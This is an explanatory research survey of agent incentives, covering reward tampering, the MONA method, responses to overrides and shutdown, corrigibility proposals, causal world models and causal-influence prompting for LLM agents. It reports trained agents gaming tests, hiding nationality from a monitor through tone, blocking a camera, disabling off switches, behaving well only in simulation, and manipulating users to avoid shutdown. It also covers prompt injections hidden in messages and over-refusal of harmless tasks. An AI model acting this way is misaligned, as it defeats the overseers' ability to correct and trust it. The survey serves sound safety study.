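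In principle, a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations could give reward only if the agent has followed a particular good policy, but a designer who knew such a policy could program it directly.

Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution in 2012, which is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has covered its own lens can still know that there are no diamonds in the goal area. But the agent might now gain by corrupting the model that produces its beliefs, which would make the rewards unreliable again. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remove this incentive as before, by having the agent judge the future using its current model and ignore later changes to it.

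The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether it has completed the task. In the grid, adding a fifth picture clears the lens, so an agent that learns to predict its future observations has a reason to track the real diamonds even while it can't see them.

### Cutting every path through the future

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to know which variables are delicate. The method in *MONA* doesn't require this, because it leaves no path to the utility through later states, whatever they contain. Any foresight has to come from the overseer, whose approval reflects how useful they expect an action to be later. The paper describes Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case of this method, with no reward from the environment.

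Its experiments compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, two of which use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that should pass them. It gets a reward for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Under ordinary training, it learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The *MONA* model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

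**Deciding on loans.** The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary model exceeded this limit. It almost never triggered a monitor that looked for references to nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The *MONA* model scored about 0.4, and the same intervention did not affect its performance.

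**Pushing a box into a hole.** The agent should push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees it do so. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, which is a form of input tampering. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final results for ordinary training and *MONA* from the data that the *MONA* team released, and added an experiment in which the overseer was itself a learned model:

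| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| *MONA* with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| *MONA* with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a short pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The pilot run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat.

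*MONA* also describes training that started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behavior, so the method can remove it as well as keep agents from discovering it.

#### Where the incentive returns

The overseer must judge actions by their expected consequences, not their actual ones. In a variant of the loan task, a second model with fixed weights read the summary and made the decision, and approval depended on the quality of that decision. The first model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this influenced the second model. In the diagram, the change adds a path from the summary through the later decision to the utility.

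Even with a suitable overseer, the agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer about an action's effects. The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. And an agent could still take the first step of a longer scheme by chance if that step earns a high immediate reward.

The main drawback is that agents don't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first mistook for a blunder. With ideal approval, *MONA* would find an optimal policy, but a real overseer can approve only what it recognises as useful. The researchers therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, in which developers could usually still detect and correct cheating.

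#### Other training methods

Some methods leave an incentive in place and try to change what a model learns from it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) let models edit the file that tested their answers and, during training, added a prompt that pointed to this loophole. Two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time, but the cheating almost disappeared when the prompt was removed after training. The path from editing the file to getting the reward remained, so further training without the prompt could still reward the same behaviour.

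*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) criticises incentive analysis with influence diagrams as descriptive, because the analysis identifies the incentives in a given causal graph. The paper's aim is to install an incentive in a running agent and measure whether behaviour changes. The criticism is fair when applied to the graphical tests on their own, but path-specific objectives and *MONA* use the graph to choose a new objective, and their experiments measure how agents behave under it.

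## How does an agent respond to being overridden or shut down?

Developers who don't fully trust an agent's objective may want to override some of its actions or shut it down. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a task. Half of the time, a supervisor's override stops the task, and the agent gets nothing. The agent can disable the override beforehand, but doing so reduces its reward by 1.

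An agent that takes overrides into account calculates a value of 10 − 1 = 9 for disabling the override and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for leaving it alone, so it disables the override. An agent that plans as if its choices always took effect calculates 9 for disabling the override and 10 for leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that common learning algorithms differ in just this way. They add one function to an ordinary MDP:

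P_A(a | π, s)

P_A gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. A Markov decision process with P_A added is called a modified-action Markov decision process. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act. It can also represent damage to a robot's motors.

The decision in the diagram is the policy Π, because the agent no longer fully controls its actions. Each action Aₜ depends on both the policy and the overrides, which are represented by P_A (Π → Aₜ and P_A → Aₜ). Training can adapt the policy to the overrides, so there is also an information link P_A → Π. This graph allows a response incentive on P_A. An agent that ignores overrides behaves as if the arrow P_A → Aₜ did not exist. Without that arrow, P_A could affect the rewards only through Π, so it would be nonrequisite.

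### What the algorithms learn

Q-learning and two versions of an algorithm called Sarsa all keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from carrying out action a in state s. After each step, they move the entry for the action that the agent actually carried out towards

reward + γ × value of the next state

where γ is the discount factor. They differ in how they value the next state:

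- **Q-learning** uses the highest value in the table for that state.
- **Virtual Sarsa** draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses its value.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the action that the agent carries out next, after any override.

In the example, with γ = 1, doing the task has a value of 10 and stopping has a value of 0. Q-learning values leaving the override on at 10, as does virtual Sarsa once its policy is to do the task. Empirical Sarsa values it at 5, because it accounts for the task going ahead only half of the time. All three value disabling the override at 9, so only empirical Sarsa disables it. A search over whole policies, such as an evolution strategy, also disables the override, because it compares the total rewards that policies earn, which are 9 with the override disabled and 5 with it left on.

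Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best values for the environment without overrides if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration does not guarantee this, because a supervisor might always block some actions.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores any override of the current action. It therefore has an incentive to reach states where overrides interfere less, but no incentive to choose actions that avoid an immediate override. A search over whole policies has both incentives. There may also be no policy for Empirical Sarsa to converge to. For example, if an override blocks an action only when the policy always chooses it, that action can look best until the policy always chooses it and the override begins.

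Earlier researchers had suggested that algorithms take overrides into account if they learn the value of the policy they are following, as Sarsa does, and ignore them otherwise. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

### Experiments with overrides

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets its choice 90% of the time. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more in each case. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

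They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and each learned the same policy every time. The expected rewards follow from the payoffs:

| Algorithm | Choice | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
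| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would get a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only in simulation. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides is sometimes undesirable. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace 90% of its choices. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

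Designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by changing which action the agent records. If a Q-learning agent records the action it chose instead of the one it carried out, it treats the whisky's effects as part of the environment and learns to avoid them. This works only if the way an action is altered depends on the state and the action chosen there, not on the rest of the policy.

Another experiment included REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy's probabilities directly. A slot machine had arms paying 1, 0 and −1, and an override favoured the arms the policy was less likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and got −0.46 on average, while the evolution strategy mostly chose the worst arm and got 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better arms and got −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to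 future work. Developers train language models with algorithms derived from REINFORCE, so the results for Q-learning may not apply to those models.

### Why responding to a command is not enough

An override acts on the agent directly, but a shutdown command may work only if the agent cooperates. A response incentive on the command means only that every optimal policy reacts to it in some way. The agent might still react wrongly, or influence whether the human gives the command.

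Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a chatbot that can manipulate its users. Suppose that continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of the users and −3 to the other half, and that shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. The chatbot sees only whether the user asks it to stop. Compare two policies:

- **Respect and obey.** The chatbot doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask. Their average utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
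- **Manipulate and invert.** The chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Their average utility is again 0.5.

Both policies respond to the request and are optimal for the users. But under the second, the chatbot would not stop if a user somehow resisted the manipulation and asked it to.

To define what is missing, Carey and Everitt use diagrams that contain the path

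D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the human's request H, and D₂ is its response. H = 0 is a request to shut down. S records whether the agent and any subagents it created have shut down, with S = 0 meaning that they have. U is the human's utility. Keeping D₂ and S separate lets the diagram represent an agent that tries to obey but has already created subagents that won't stop.

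A policy is **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent shuts down if the human asks, even in situations where the human would not normally ask.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down. The human may also ask more often than necessary.
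- **Caution:** E(U_{S=0}) ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down has a non-negative expected utility, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

These conditions guarantee that the agent does not harm the human on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would not harm the human on average.

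The chatbot can do harm if any one of the conditions fails:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Condition that fails | Users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores requests to stop | obedience | −1 |
| Obeys, but persuades users not to ask | vigilance | −1 |
| Obeys, but makes shutdown cost users 5 | caution | −1 |

In the last case, users who lose 3 from continuing would lose 5 from shutdown, so even a vigilant user lets the chatbot continue.

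The definition doesn't exclude all manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might not shut it down, because it does more good than harm.

### Serving people without leaving them in control

Vigilance can require constant supervision. Carey and Everitt therefore also define shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whether or not the actual human asks. A cautious agent with this property is also beneficial on average. But "manipulate and invert" is shutdown aligned, so the property does not ensure that the human is in control.

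One test of control is whether the agent would still serve people whose wishes were different. AI safety researcher Alexander Turner called this non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt's version changes the human's utility and requests but holds the agent's policy fixed, so the change is a post-policy intervention. To pass, the policy must still do at least as well as shutting down.

Suppose users now care only about getting what they ask for, with a utility of 1 if they do and −1 if they don't. "Respect and obey" gives them 1 and "manipulate and invert" gives them −1. Always shutting down would give them 0 on average, since half of them ask for shutdown.

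Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes this test for every change that preserves the human's vigilance. The result does not include caution, because an agent that makes the outcome of shutdown very bad can still outperform shutdown.

### Which objectives make an agent instructable?

**Utility indifference** compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. If the override in the opening example were a shutdown request, the agent would get 10 whether or not the request came. Leaving the shutdown mechanism alone would then be worth 10, and disabling it 9. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes one aim of such methods as "effective disbelief", in which an agent acts as if a particular event could never happen.

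The weakness of this approach is that the agent acts as if no shutdown request will come, so it doesn't prepare for one and may create subagents that can't be shut down. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference can ensure the agent obeys requests that actually occur, but only under strong assumptions. One is that an agent that is indifferent to the request won't make the human less vigilant.

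**Causal indifference** makes the agent prepare for both requests. With R_N for the reward for its normal task and R_S for a reward that penalises failure to shut down, it maximises

E(R_N | do(H = 1)) + E(R_S | do(H = 0))

The interventions remove any benefit the agent would get from influencing H, as a path-specific objective does. The second term gives the agent a reason to keep itself and its subagents able to shut down. If an obedient policy exists and indifference leads to vigilance and caution, a large enough penalty makes the agent shutdown instructable.

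The assumption about vigilance can fail for both methods. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the human directly raises the agent's task reward. Both kinds of agent therefore manipulate the human, and as a side effect the human sometimes fails to request a shutdown they need. The human's average utility is −0.25, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

In **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning**, the agent instead tries to maximise the human's utility, which it must infer from the human's behaviour. This can make the agent shutdown aligned if it learns the human's values and correctly understands their requests. The approach is risky if the agent's model of the human is wrong. Suppose the chatbot adopts "manipulate and invert", but its manipulation has no effect on what users ask for. It then stops for users who want to continue and continues for the others,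 so users' average utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. Obeying would have given 0.5.

In **constrained optimisation**, Carey and Everitt's own proposal, the agent maximises its task reward using only policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If such a policy exists, it is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, and designers who could specify that could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They also note that "shutdown" needs a careful definition for a system that runs something like an electricity network.

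### Planning in a world without a stop button

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds disbelief into an agent with two diagrams. The first, the learning world, shows the agent's real interaction with its surroundings, including the records it learns from. The second, the planning world, is a model built partly from those records, in which the agent works out its best policy. At each step, the agent does in the learning world what would be best in the planning world.

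Pressing the stop button in the learning world switches the agent to doing nothing. In the planning world, pressing it doesn't change what the agent does, so the agent again compares 10 with 9 and has no direct incentive to disable the button. Q-learning ignores overrides because of how it updates its table, whereas Holtman's diagrams explicitly show the false assumption that the button has no effect on the agent.

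Holtman argues that the reward function defines the best policy in the planning world, and the real agent just carries out the resulting actions. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the button stands in the way of its reward, because this objection confuses the planning world with the real one.

The design has several limits:

- **Indirect incentives.** The planning world still contains people and a button. If controlling the button would change how those people treat the agent, the agent may have a reason to control it.
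- **Physical parts.** In a related design, people can update the reward function through a terminal, and the agent plans as if its current reward function will never change. It is indifferent to the terminal's signal but might still want the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far away and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal.
- **Imaginary people.** The terminal doesn't work in the planning world. In Holtman's earlier simulations, people there ended up attacking the agent because of this, which also affected what the agent did in the real world.
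- **Subagents.** Stopping the main agent doesn't stop any others it has built, and it has no reason to give them stop buttons. Holtman describes this problem as unsolved.

The agent's learned model can also be wrong, and a random exploratory action can damage the button. Holtman therefore recommends several independent safety mechanisms, including one that stops the agent if its expected utility in the planning world rises above a set limit.

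### Recent work on corrigibility

An agent's willingness to accept correction is usually called corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. According to the paper, this meets obedience, the first of Carey and Everitt's conditions, while vigilance and caution depend on the original goal.

An agent that shares the human's goals may still resist shutdown if it has private information, according to a result by Garber and colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025). The agent may expect the human to shut it down by mistake.

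*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that ranks deference above usefulness. The agent has five utilities, in order of priority: letting the human decide, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. In a one-step game, the agent's best policy is always to wait for the human's decision, whatever each side knows.

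Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can defer to someone who approves a harmful action, or do good while disobeying, as "manipulate and invert" does. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that vigilance. Nayebi's truthfulness utility does not impose this requirement, because it penalises false statements but gives the maximum score to an agent that tells the human nothing.

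Researchers disagree about whether an agent should ever encourage its own shutdown. Indifference methods are designed to remove any reason for the agent to influence whether a human requests shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, because encouraging a request may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey and Everitt's definition also permits an agent to encourage a request, and may require it to do so if the human would otherwise fail to ask.

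*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers making shutdown the agent's primary goal, so that an agent capable enough to overcome its safeguards would use that ability to turn itself off. But such an agent might first create other powerful systems to make sure it had really shut down.

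## Does an agent need a causal model, and is it the one in the diagram?

A CID describes the world as the analyst sees it, but an agent acts on what it has learned. If the two differ, the incentive tests can give a wrong forecast.

In the recommender example, neutral posts get a click rate of 0.5, while polarising posts get 0.4 at first and 0.7 once they have shifted users' opinions. If the recommender has learned the arrow from posts to opinions, it values polarising posts at 0.7 and chooses them, as the incentive test predicts. If its model lacks the arrow, it values them at 0.4 and chooses neutral posts.

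The agent's model can also have an arrow pointing the wrong way. A pilot who believes that the fuel gauge controls how much fuel is in the tank would push the needle to "full" and take off. An analyst whose diagram has the arrow running from tank to gauge would have no reason to expect this.

A third recommender might have found by trial and error that polarising posts end up with a click rate of 0.7, without learning anything about opinions. It behaves exactly like the one that knows the whole diagram until something changes. If both learn that their next users never change their opinions, the recommender that knows why polarising posts work switches to neutral ones, while the other has no reason to switch.

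### Adapting to change requires a causal model

In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. However, their theorem counts a rule as a model even if it always takes the same action. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more demanding version in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent is told how its environment has changed and must choose a policy without further practice. If its regret (the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy) is low for a large enough set of changes, its policies contain an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility.

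The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, an intervention can fix the cheese on the left, or swap left and right. The set also includes mixtures, which apply one of several local interventions at random with known probabilities. It includes changes that hide some of the agent's observations, too. It leaves out changes that make one variable depend on another, because whether such a change is possible depends on which way the arrows point.

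The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility only directly, not by way of other variables.
- No single policy is best in every environment. A mouse that should always go right doesn't need to know why.
- The agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't see, and these variables include all common causes.
- The numbers contain no exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change how widely another one varies but not its average, and so leave expected utility untouched. Such cases have probability zero if the numbers come from a smooth distribution.

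The converse also holds: an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy after any of these changes.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for recovering the model. Suppose the floor is dry, so the mouse always reaches the square it chooses. Alice cooks nine days out of ten and puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.8. Bob cooks on the other days and puts it there with probability 0.3. An experimenter knows what the mouse wants but none of these numbers, and sees only which way the mouse goes.

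The experimenter announces a mixture. With probability q, Alice will cook, and otherwise the cheese will go on the left. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.8q and going left with probability 1 − 0.8q. As q rises, an optimal mouse switches from left to right at q = 0.625, where both directions succeed half of the time. From this, the experimenter can calculate

P(cheese on the right | do(cook = Alice)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

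A similar mixture for Bob gives 0.3. This differs from the probability for Alice, so the cook affects where the cheese is. To find out how often Alice cooks, the experimenter replaces "Alice will cook" with "whoever normally cooks will cook". The mouse now switches at q = 2/3, so the overall probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.75, which means Alice cooks 90% of the time.

So the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* similarly gives the intuition that, to control its utility despite disturbances, an agent must know what affects the utility, what affects those causes, and so on.

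An imperfect mouse gives a less precise estimate for Alice. If its regret can be as high as 0.04, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.65, so the estimate could be anything from 0.77 to 0.83. Doubling the allowed regret widens the range to 0.74–0.87. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak arrows may go undetected. They also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered causal models from the simulated agents' choices. The experiment tests the procedure, but not whether trained systems are robust enough for it to apply.

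The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to predict from the gauge whether the tank is full, using only records of the two. If someone then jams the needle at "full", the system should ignore the gauge. But the records fit either variable causing the other, so without experiments or further assumptions, no training method can guarantee that the system will adapt correctly.

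The recovered model may cover only part of the analyst's diagram, because the experimenter has to supply the list of variables and the procedure recovers only those that influence the agent's utility. For example, an agent could be perfectly robust without knowing about the vase it breaks on the way to the cheese, if the vase doesn't affect its utility.

### When actions affect the environment

The first condition excludes every instrumental control incentive except on the utility itself. The 2024 theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the cases that matter most for safety, such as the recommender that shifts opinions.

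The proof relies on this condition when it compares two actions at the switching point. If the action does not affect the environment, the same probabilities appear on both sides of the comparison, and the experimenter can solve for the unknown one. If the action does affect the environment, each action has its own probabilities.

The icy floor shows what can go wrong. If the mouse keeps its footing with probability s and the cheese is on the right with probability p, going right beats going left by

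(2s − 1)(2p − 1)

Moving the cheese changes only the second factor, and the mouse switches direction when that factor changes sign. This happens at the same point whether s is 0.75 or 0.95. Local interventions on the mouse's position don't help determine s either, since fixing the position makes the choice irrelevant and swapping left and right only reverses the sign. We can therefore infer from the mouse's choices that it usually keeps its footing, but not how often.

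Richens and Everitt expected that the condition could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives one set of assumptions under which the causal model can be recovered. The decision must also affect the utility directly, and the experimenter must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. For the recommender, the experimenter would have to know in advance how posts change opinions, which is what we wanted to find out.

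One way around this is to study a sequence of decisions. The workshop paper treats yesterday's decision as a chance variable with a fixed policy and studies only today's. If posts take a day to change opinions, the recommender's choice of today's post can show whether it models how yesterday's post changed them. The method works only if the agent responds optimally to every change, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

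### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent might instead face a fixed environment and a wide range of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show that such an agent must have learned to predict what its actions lead to if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences.

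The recovery procedure again makes the agent choose. Suppose someone returns the mouse to the middle after each attempt, and it must go right many times. Before starting, it commits to one of two goals: landing on the right at most k times, or more than k times. The value of k at which it changes its commitment shows how often it expects to keep its footing, which its choice of direction could not reveal. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

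√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.75 and n = 101, the maximum error is 0.06 for an optimal agent and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. For any fixed δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Therefore, even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have an accurate model if it reaches the required success rate, although it may know little about rare events. An agent that pursues goals only for the next step need not have learned any transition probabilities.

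Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered models still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

An agent can predict transitions without knowing what causes them. Suppose a pilot's model predicts that after refuelling, the tank is full and the gauge reads "full". This is enough to plan for any goal that involves the two, but it doesn't show whether the tank affects the gauge or the reverse. The pilot needs to know this if someone tampers with the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

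*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirements on the agent, which may act at random and needs low regret only on average over a set of tests. In each test, the agent bets on whether some outcome will follow a given series of actions. If the mouse keeps its footing 75% of the time, an agent that bets against this one time in ten wins 70% of its bets, instead of the 75% it would win by always betting on it. Low average regret therefore means few wrong bets, except on outcomes with a probability close to 50%.

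Nayebi's results also cover agents that see only part of the state. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, a successful agent must remember which one occurred. For example, a mouse may need to remember that it found the left-hand square empty two steps ago. Simple bets show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not how likely. We can measure that by offering the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds.

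If choosing an action amounts to intervening on it, the transition probabilities recovered in the fully observed case are interventional, of the form P(next state | state, do(action)). Nayebi proves that these probabilities do not in general determine counterfactuals. One patch of ice and two separate patches give the same transition probabilities, so a mouse could do perfectly on all these tests without knowing what would have happened if it had gone the other way.

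### What the theorems leave open about the agent's internals

These procedures all rely only on the agent's behavior. A table listing the best policy for every possible change would satisfy the 2024 theorem, although nothing in it would look like a graph. Richens and colleagues stress that their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

Evidence about an agent's internals has to come from examining them directly. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a small GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the model's activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

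The theorems also don't imply that developers must build a graph into the agent. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned world models with and without a causal graph on matched data. In unfamiliar conditions, the graph made no difference to the models' errors when they could observe everything, but it limited errors when they could observe only part of the environment.

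Another difficulty is that the theorems recover the true model of the environment, because an agent with false beliefs would have high regret. But to forecast a flawed agent's behaviour, we need to know what it believes. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists identifying such beliefs as a goal for future work. One use would be to find out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate.

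### Why designers need causal knowledge too

Designers can't work out every incentive from statistics alone. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a published decision rule. They distinguish improvement, which changes the quality the rule is meant to measure, from gaming, which changes only the measurement.

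Suppose an insurer's records show that people who sleep longer are fitter, and the insurer considers a discount for long sleepers. If sleep makes people fitter, the discount can improve customers' fitness. If fitness makes people sleep longer, customers may take sleeping pills to get the discount and be no fitter than before. The records fit both explanations. A method for always correctly predicting whether the discount would improve fitness could therefore also be used to determine which way the causal arrow between sleep and fitness points.

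Miller and colleagues prove more generally that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Their result is about the designer's knowledge, whereas Richens and Everitt's is about the agent's. So a designer without a causal model may be unable to find an incentive that a robust agent would know how to exploit.

### Language models that draw their own diagrams

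Another approach is to have the agent draw the diagram. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model receives a task and a list of available actions. The model builds a CID by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, and labels each utility node as helpfulness or safety. A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles. The diagram is then added to the agent's prompt as text, with instructions to consider the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

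In one test, a user asks an agent based on GPT-4o to share their latest message, which contains a verification code. With a diagram that includes a "privacy violation" node, the agent asks for consent first. With an ordinary safety prompt, it says it shouldn't share sensitive information but shares the message anyway.

Hahm and colleagues tested four models on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which an agent is asked to write or run harmful code:

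| Model | Refusals, basic prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, own diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, own diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

Revising the diagram made little difference here, because the danger is already visible in the code. It mattered much more on MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a phone and often discover the danger partway through a task. For example, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the agent then finds that the messages are about planning a theft. GPT-4o refused 80% of the high-risk tasks when it could revise its diagram and 37% when it couldn't.

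Hahm and colleagues report no noticeable side effects from the extra caution on MobileSafetyBench, but they also report that GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer low-risk tasks, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading messages. On a third benchmark, AgentHarm, agents also refused harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Each action cost about three times as much as with the other prompts. Using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost on RedCode-Exec with similar results.

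The method also depends on the model drawing a sensible diagram. Ten phone tasks had malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with a diagram and one with the safety prompt. Qwen resisted three either way, and Gemini resisted one with a diagram and none without. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the malicious instructions.

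The program that checks the diagrams can detect a cycle but not a false arrow, and the agent doesn't use the diagram to calculate an optimal policy. The gains may therefore come partly from prompting the model to list possible harms, which it could do without arrows. All four models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones. A model also doesn't necessarily act on the diagram it writes down. One could test this by changing an arrow and checking whether the agent's choices change accordingly.
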